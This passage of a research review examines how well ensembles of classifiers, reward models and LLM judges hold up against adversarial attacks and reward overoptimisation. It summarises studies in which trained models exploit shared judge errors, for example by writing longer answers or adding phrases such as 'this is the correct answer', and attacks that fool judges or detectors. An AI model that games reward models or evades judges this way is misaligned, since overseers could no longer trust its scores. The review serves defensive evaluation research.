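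The size of the vectors may not matter much either. When the attacked and tested classifiers differed by only 50 dimensions, accuracy still averaged 77%. Each classifier had its own word vectors and its own training run, and those differences alone could stop adversarial texts from transferring. The study did not test this with a second classifier of the same vector size, but the results of Mein and colleagues' retrained BERT on film reviews suggest that one would have done about as well.

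### Paraphrasing before classification

The detector in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (December 2025) varies both the input and the classifier. A language model writes several paraphrases of a post. Five separately pretrained classifiers (BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ALBERT) then score the original and every paraphrase, and the system averages all the scores.

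The table shows attack success rates on a dataset of Twitter rumours. The synonym attack is the stricter version of TextFooler that Morris and colleagues developed.

| Attack | BERT | BERT with paraphrases | Five classifiers with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings | 56.9% | 16.0% | 12.1% |
| Synonyms | 58.3% | 16.4% | 15.2% |
| Edits suggested by a language model | 43.6% | 23.3% | 15.0% |
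| Changes at several levels | 75.0% | 31.9% | 19.7% |

Paraphrasing accounted for most of the reduction in attack success. It cut the success rate of the synonym attack by 42 points, and adding four more classifiers cut it by only one more. This makes sense because a paraphrase is likely to remove the words the attacker chose. The extra classifiers helped more against the last two attacks, cutting their success rates by 8 and 12 points.

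The paper supports the design with a lower bound on the probability of a correct answer:

1 − σ² / [(N + 1)δ²].

Here N is the number of paraphrases, σ² is the variance of the scores, and δ is the distance between their expected value and the decision threshold. The bound approaches 1 as N grows, but only because the calculation treats the scores as uncorrelated. If they are correlated, the benefit of adding paraphrases is limited in the same way as the benefit of adding ensemble members. An attacker who gets a misleading phrase to survive most paraphrases would exploit this correlation.

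The figures would measure direct attacks only if each search queried the complete system, including the paraphrasing. In a later experiment, the paper adds learned weights and adversarial training and tests every defence on altered texts prepared in advance. The last attack in the table, which was not used to train this version, succeeded against it 13.2% of the time, compared with 30.7% against BERT alone. Because the texts were not adapted to the defence, this result gives little evidence of how well it would resist an attacker who can adapt to it.

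The same study offers some evidence for ensembles of adversarially trained text models. A BERT trained on adversarial examples still failed on 63.4% of attempts under the worst of the four attacks. An ensemble of five classifiers, all trained similarly, failed on 27.0%. The difference is large, but the ensemble also included four other pretrained models, some of which may be more robust than BERT, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of averaging from the benefit of those models.

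### Cost compared with one robust model

SHIELD takes little extra memory or computation to run. With five heads, it adds about 8% to BERT's parameters, and the large shared part of the network processes each text only once. Five separate copies of BERT need five times the memory and computation.

PAD trains only about 1% as many parameters as three separate models would have. But its sub-models diverge in the first attention layer, so everything after that layer has to run three times for each text. The harmful-content detector takes far more computation. With ten paraphrases, for example, it would run the classifier 55 times per post and also need a language model to write the paraphrases.

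An adversarially trained model takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one, because the extra work happens during training. In Grefenstette and colleagues' experiments, each training step included a seven-step attack. Searching for adversarial examples is slower for text, and Yang and colleagues generated them for only a quarter of their training data. Their results may therefore understate what adversarial training can do with more compute.

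PAD compares less favorably with ASCC. On film reviews, ASCC did as well as PAD against TextFooler while running BERT once per text instead of three times. PAD was much better against BertAttack, and it kept its accuracy on unaltered SNLI sentence pairs at 88.4%, while ASCC's fell to 83.0%. A defender who mainly expects synonym swaps could reasonably choose ASCC. PAD's extra runs may be worthwhile against more varied attacks if its gains hold up against an attack designed to defeat it.

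## Reward models: ensembles under optimisation pressure

The attacks discussed so far were deliberate, but ordinary use puts similar pressure on a reward model. A reward model scores the quality of text, usually after training on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. Developers use the scores to train a language model or choose among its outputs. Favouring high scores also favours any error that raises a score, so developers often average several reward models to limit this. Averaging helps more here than it did against most direct attacks on classifiers, but, as with classifiers, it doesn't remove errors that all the models share.

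### A search without an attacker

Best-of-n sampling has a language model write n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Both methods try many texts and keep those that raise the score, much as TextFooler keeps substitutions that lower a model's score. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, a reward model therefore has to be reliable on the kinds of text that optimisation finds, as well as on the examples people have already labelled.

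Unlike an adversarial attack, the search has no original text to stay close to. The answer can be anything the language model can write, and only the penalty limits it. Nobody is trying to deceive the reward model either, and much of the search is useful because better answers usually get higher scores.

Overoptimisation occurs when further optimisation raises a reward model's score but lowers real quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it with a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They optimised language models against smaller reward models and tracked the gold score. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score rose at first and then fell.

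*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Once the easy improvements in quality run out, exploiting the bias may be the easiest way to raise the score.

### Five pretraining runs, five fine-tuning runs

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether ensembles prevent this. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion weights, and fine-tuned each copy five times per task. This gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles faithfully.

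The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data but disagreed about the answers that optimisation selected. When two of the largest models each picked the best of 16 Reddit summaries, they chose the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 40% if they did not.

Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models whose members differed either in fine-tuning seed alone or in pretraining seed. The table shows how often a larger reward model scored the selected answer above one from the unoptimised language model.

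| Score used for selection (largest models) | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Assistant answers, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Fine-tuning seeds, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Pretraining seeds, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Pretraining seeds, median | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Pretraining seeds, mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Pretraining seeds, lowest score | 88.3% | 79.2% |

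Both kinds of ensemble did better than a single reward model, and the improvement was larger when the members were pretrained separately. Simply averaging the members' scores worked at least as well as more cautious ways of combining them.

Reinforcement learning optimises against the reward model much harder than best-of-n sampling does, and the benefit of ensembling was clearer there. The next table gives the larger reward model's score for assistant answers after training against the smallest reward models. A lower penalty lets the language model move further from where it started.

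| Penalty weight | One reward model | Fine-tuning seeds, mean | Pretraining seeds, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The ensembles delayed overoptimisation and made the fall in score smaller, especially the one with separate pretraining, but all three columns still show it. With the largest reward models, the score fell only for the single model, and only slightly, even at a penalty of 0.01.

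These figures are probably too favourable, because the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data and may share some of the smaller models' errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a separate language model, PaLM 2, as the judge, ensembles still beat single models, but more of the reinforcement-learning runs showed overoptimisation.

### An error that every member shared

In the assistant task, lists made up about 8% of both the answers people preferred and those they rejected, so the preference data gave no reason to favour lists. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble with separately pretrained members, about half of the language model's answers were lists. Training against three of the members individually had the same effect.

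The other tasks had similar problems. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error. Ensembles also helped little on the news task.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation moves the text far from anything in the training data, where the reward models all extrapolate in the same wrong way and their agreement looks like confidence. The models had different pretraining seeds but shared an architecture, a source of pretraining text and the preference data.

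### What each combination rule can do

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reached a more optimistic conclusion using cautious rules. Besides the mean, they tested the lowest score in the ensemble and a variance-penalised score,

mean − λ × variance,

where λ sets how heavily disagreement counts. In the hypothetical example below, λ is 0.5. Text A is the better answer, with a real quality of 2, while B and C have a real quality of 1.

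| Text | Three members' scores | Mean | Lowest | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2, 2.0, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| B | 6.0, 0.5, 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.58 |
| C | 3.2, 3.0, 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.99 |

Between A and B, the mean selects B because one member badly overrates it, while the other two rules select A. These more cautious rules can reject an excellent answer, however, if a single member underrates it.

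If the choice is between A and C, all three rules pick C. Every member scores C exactly one point above A, so C's mean and lowest score are one point higher and its variance is the same. No weighting of the members would change this. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove more generally that an error that all members share cannot be detected from the scores alone, because the members would give the same scores if the text really were that good.

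Taking the lowest score also requires the members' scores to be on a common scale. Training on pairs of answers determines only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so each member can add an arbitrary constant to all its scores for that prompt. The constants don't affect which answer has the highest mean, but a member whose scores are all five points lower than the others' would set the minimum by itself. For this reason, Eisenstein and colleagues added a training term that keeps scores near zero.

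### Why the two studies of 2023 disagreed

Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues. They used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters to label pairs of answers, then trained five small reward models on the labels. The five differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, and most experiments used models with 44 million parameters. In one version, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

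In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward score has no natural zero. With noisy labels, selecting answers by the ensemble's mean score still led to overoptimisation, while selecting by its lowest score or a variance-penalised score did not.

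In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules prevented overoptimisation only when combined with a small penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced final quality.

Coste and colleagues got better results with the less varied kind of ensemble, so the type of seed cannot explain the difference. Their gold model probably explains much of it. The gold model defined what counted as a good answer, so if it and the small models both overrated long answers, the experiment would not have detected the error. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and examined the answers directly, so they could find errors that the models shared.

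The small models trained on noisy labels probably also made more errors that other members of the ensemble didn't share. With these labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5 times when Coste and colleagues trained a language model against the mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. Training against the mean evidently favoured answers that only some members overrated, which cautious rules are good at rejecting. The results of Eisenstein and colleagues fit this. On Reddit summaries, the cautious rules did slightly better than the mean with the smallest models and worse with the largest.

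Eisenstein and colleagues also optimised for longer, training for 20,000 steps at each penalty, roughly to convergence, while Coste and colleagues usually stopped after 3,000. The steps are not directly comparable, but a shorter search can make an ensemble look safer. The pair of image networks, for example, looked safer under shorter attacks and failed only under a 500-step one.

### Reward models and judges in 2025 and 2026

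Ensembles are still the main way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026). But the models of 2023 are small by current standards, and many developers now use a general language model as a judge, often with a written list of criteria. Recent studies mostly combine different judges and reward models instead of models trained with different seeds. They support the finding that ensembles reduce overoptimisation without eliminating it, and offer little evidence that a cautious rule can solve the problem.

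*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a reward is close to the true one on average, improvements in it carry over to real quality, and uses this to explain why ensembles help. But averaging an ensemble's rewards brings the result closer to the true reward only to the extent that its members' errors cancel.

Afrin and Shihab work out how this limits best-of-n sampling. Averaging K scorers multiplies the variance of their error by ρ + (1 − ρ)/K, the expression derived earlier for classifiers, with ρ now the correlation between two scorers' errors. Apart from a constant for each prompt, the selected answer's score exceeds its real quality on average by at most

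σ √(2 (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K) ln n),

where σ is the typical size of one scorer's error and n is the number of answers. With five scorers and ρ = 0.5, this limit is 23% lower than for one scorer. But more searching uses up the advantage: the limit for an ensemble choosing among 46 answers is as high as for one scorer choosing among 10.

They also tested five judges on school mathematics problems, with 32 answers to each problem from a very small language model. Five judges picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than one judge on average, and overrated the selected answers much less. No rule for combining the judges' scores clearly beat the plain mean. Selecting by the mean gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, and selecting by the lowest score gave one for 10.8%, a difference of one problem in 120. The language model solved only about 3% of the problems per attempt, so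 the test had little power to detect differences between the rules.

Dropping answers on which judges disagree may work better than averaging the judges' scores. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 4 billion weights to answer medical questions. Training against the mean of two judges gave a score of 0.307, between the 0.296 and 0.338 from training against each judge alone. Dropping the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most raised the score to 0.347. With a different pair of judges, a version that also gave more weight to confident judges reached 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge.

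The gain depended on the cut-off. On a smaller test, ignoring 5% of the answers raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but ignoring 2% lowered it to 0.273 and ignoring 9% lowered it to 0.301. These jumps suggest that training runs vary a good deal by chance. On science questions, the improvement over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

Ignoring disputed answers also doesn't help with errors the judges share. Training against any one of four judges, from three companies, lengthened the answers from an average of about 1,600 characters to between 3,000 and 4,700. For one of these judges, a length penalty kept the answers short without lowering their score, so most of the extra text was apparently useless.

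Some of the errors that reward models share come from the language model they start from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models based on Llama and Gemma, two families of language models, with the same preference data and settings. When scoring one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based models tended to favour words such as "freedom", and the Gemma-based ones words such as "love". The gap narrowed with more preference data and closed at about 100,000 pairs. An ensemble whose members differ only in their fine-tuning seed would keep the bias of their shared base model.

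Members of ensembles that use less compute have even more in common. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that put several output layers on one network or train a small set of additional weights for each member, and reports that the additional weights protect better than the multiple output layers.

Collecting new preferences addresses shared errors more directly, because people can give low ratings to the answers that optimisation has begun to produce. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated these preferences with a gold reward model and retrained a second reward model on them over several rounds. The retrained model became more robust each round, though a little overoptimisation remained after four rounds.

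Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, compared adding judges with adding ground truth. They trained a language model on school mathematics, and the reward was the probability that a judge would answer "yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. With one judge, accuracy rose above 90% and later collapsed while the reward kept rising. By then the solutions were full of phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

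Using four judges from different developers did not prevent the collapse. The reward was the average of the logarithms of their probabilities, which is a fairly cautious rule. If three judges give 99% and one gives 1%, the reward is equivalent to a probability of 31%, whereas a plain average would be about 75%. The language model still found phrases that most of the judges accepted. A single judge that was given the correct answer for 1% of the problems did better than all four, and accuracy fell only slightly with that judge.

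## Combining separately developed language models

Models from different developers may differ in architecture, training data and training recipe, unlike the members of a seed ensemble. Adversarial texts transferred less often between older classifiers that differed in tokenisation or architecture, so a group of separately developed language models might resist attacks better than a seed ensemble does. However, these models make many of the same mistakes on ordinary questions, and the most capable models tend to have more mistakes in common. Mixed groups have resisted adversarial text better than single models in some tests, but it is rarely clear that the attack targeted the whole group.

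### The same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. The average was 42% on the first leaderboard, where picking wrong answers at random would give 13%, and 60% on the second, where it would give 33%.

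Models from the same developer agreed on more of their errors, and so did more accurate models from different developers. On the first leaderboard, a shared architecture or developer mattered more than accuracy. On the second, a shared developer added about 2 percentage points to the agreement rate, while raising one model's accuracy by one standard deviation added more than 5.

Agreement by chance depends on accuracy, since two models that are usually right will usually agree. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

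(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the chance that two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. Expected agreement is the chance that two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For example, two models that are each 80% accurate on four-option questions have an expected agreement of about 65%. If their observed agreement is 80%, CAPA is about 0.42.

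Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. On two sets of difficult questions, CAPA, a measure of how much models' mistakes overlap, rose strongly with accuracy. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

Neither baseline accounts for some wrong options being more plausible than others, so part of the excess agreement may have nothing to do with shared training. More importantly, the models made these errors on questions that nobody had altered to mislead them. The errors show that a vote among separately developed models will correct fewer mistakes than a vote among independent ones, but not how the models would respond to an attack. Models that err on the same questions may still react differently to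 a changed word.

### How many votes a panel is worth

A common summary of shared errors is the effective number of votes. If K models have an average correlation r between their errors, their average error rate varies as much as that of

K / (1 + (K − 1)r)

independent models. This is the inverse of the expression ρ + (1 − ρ)/K derived earlier, with r in place of ρ.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families label 1,000 MNLI sentence pairs, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. Models from the same family were only slightly more correlated than models from different families, and the three most correlated pairs were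 all from different families.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, and when they were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Many of the pairs were ambiguous, but even on the 179 where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

In the linear model, the budget needed for a direct attack grows with the square root of the effective number of votes. If the judges' responses to altered text were correlated at 0.39, attacking all nine would take about 1.5 times the budget of attacking one. But Kohli measured errors on unaltered text, so the correlation under attack could be higher or lower.

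In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models as judges. The models picked the better answer in each of 400 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
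| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

Although the three strongest judges came from different developers, their effective number of votes was below 1.5. Adding the weaker models raised this number but made the majority vote less accurate. However, on 300 pairs about the safety of answers, where the strongest judges had no large advantage, the mixed panel scored 71.3%, compared with 68.0% for the three strongest judges.

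Changing the model can give more variety than changing the seed. Hossain and colleagues trained two copies of a small judge with different seeds and found an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, while different models averaged 0.24. But the errors of the strongest judges from different developers were more correlated than those of the two copies, although the figures come from different experiments.

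Wrong labels in the test data may account for some of the correlation between strong judges. Suppose that 3% of the labels are wrong, that strong judges are all marked wrong on those pairs, and that their other errors are independent. If each judge's total error rate is 8%, the wrong labels alone produce a correlation of about 0.36. Afrin and Shihab prove a related result for numerical scores, in which random error in the reference scores looks exactly like an error common to every judge. To remove this effect, they suggest comparing judges with two references whose errors are unrelated, such as an exact checker and a separate judge.

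A low average correlation can also be misleading. Some judges tend to favour an answer because of its position, and Hossain and colleagues reversed labels on pairs where these judges already backed the worse answer. As the share of reversed labels rose to 20%, the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number of votes appeared to rise from 3.4 to 6.0, even though the majority had become less reliable. An attacker who fools just enough members to win a vote could have a similar effect.

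### When voting beats the best member

Separately developed models can differ greatly in quality, so a group of them should be compared with its best member as well as its average one. The table shows this comparison for Kohli's nine judges and for the 15 models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026).

| Task | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
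| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Colombian law | 84.3% | 90.5% |

On the legal questions, at least one model was right 98.4% of the time, but the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Weighting the votes does not solve the problem. When Kohli weighted each judge by its accuracy, the result on MNLI rose by only 0.2 points.

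A defender needs correctly labelled examples to find the best model, and may choose a poor one without them. On MNLI, the weakest of the nine judges was right only 64.4% of the time, so a defender who would otherwise have picked it would have done better using the vote.

A combination of models can also do better than any of its members. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses language models to check product labels for online shops, combined 21 judges made from different models and prompts. The 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still did better than any single judge. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

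### Mixed groups under attack

Language models from different developers share some adversarial weaknesses. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied 20 open-weight models and found that those with similar internal representations tended to be vulnerable to the same harmful prompts.

Language models used as judges can share simple weaknesses even when they come from different developers. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested whether judges would accept answers that contained no solution. One such answer fooled large Llama and Qwen models 60% to 90% of the time, and others fooled GPT-4o up to 35% of the time. A vote between models with the same weakness would offer little protection. Judges trained to reject these answers almost never accepted them.

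*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) reports the clearest gain from mixing models. The attack automatically searched for text that would change a judge model's verdict or shift its score by at least two points. Its success rate against single judges ranged from 42.9% for Claude 3 Opus to 73.8% for a small Gemma model. It succeeded much less often against committees of different models.

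| Committee | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Three models | 39.4% |
| Five models | 26.8% |
| Seven models | 19.3% |

Maloyan compares these figures with the 73.8% for the small Gemma model, a reduction of about 55 percentage points for seven judges. Compared with Claude 3 Opus, the most robust single judge, the reduction is about 24 points, and the committee of three is no better within the margin of error. The larger committees are still clearly better than Opus, but they require running five or seven models for each verdict. In preliminary experiments, committees from one model family helped much less.

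It is unclear whether the search used the committee's own verdicts. If it targeted single judges, the committees faced only transferred attacks. If a text had an independent 35% chance of fooling each of seven judges, it would fool a majority about 20% of the time, so the seven-judge result could arise without any special resistance to direct attacks. The same doubt applies to the ensemble of detectors in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*.

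Changing how a judge is used can matter as much as adding judges. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that tests of 15 attacks on 12 models found weaknesses in every type of judge, and that changing the prompt template alone could shift robustness by up to 40 percentage points. Separately developed judges that use the same poor template may therefore share a weakness unrelated to their training.

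### Fragile members and attacks on several models

Because separately developed models differ in robustness, a combination can be easier to fool than its strongest member. Suppose an ensemble takes the majority vote of three models whose gradients are at right angles, and an attacker needs changes of size 1, 1 and 3 to fool them individually. Fooling both weaker models, and so the ensemble, takes a change of about 1.41, which is less than half the change needed to fool the third model alone.

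*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* found this kind of limit when attacking combinations of image encoders. A similar problem appeared in *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods* (2026), which combined three methods for detecting text written by a language model. The combination's F1 score was 80.6 on unaltered text, higher than that of any of its parts, but fell to 67.2 on paraphrased text. When tested alone, two of the parts lost almost nothing, while the third lost 19.6 points and presumably caused much of the decline. The paraphrases do not appear to have been tailored to the combined detector, so a direct attack might have lowered its score further.

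An attacker can also prepare for several models at once. In *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) trained a language model to rewrite text to evade a group of detectors. Four detectors set to wrongly flag 1% of human writing caught an average of only 2.4% of the rewritten texts. The attack also worked on detectors not used in training. This is closer to a direct attack on an ensemble, but the 2.4% is an average of the detectors' separate results, so it doesn't measure how well they would do if their decisions were combined.

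A decisive test would attack the ensemble's combined output, then attack its most robust member using the same number of queries and the same check that the correct answer had not changed. Research published in 2025 and 2026 appears not to include this comparison for separately developed language models. It would require more computation than the same test on small classifiers, because every trial text has to go through several large language models.

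An ensemble may be safer in practice than in tests that give attackers access to it, provided outsiders cannot query it and do not know which models it contains. But that protection comes partly from secrecy, and an attacker can still build a substitute ensemble from publicly available models.
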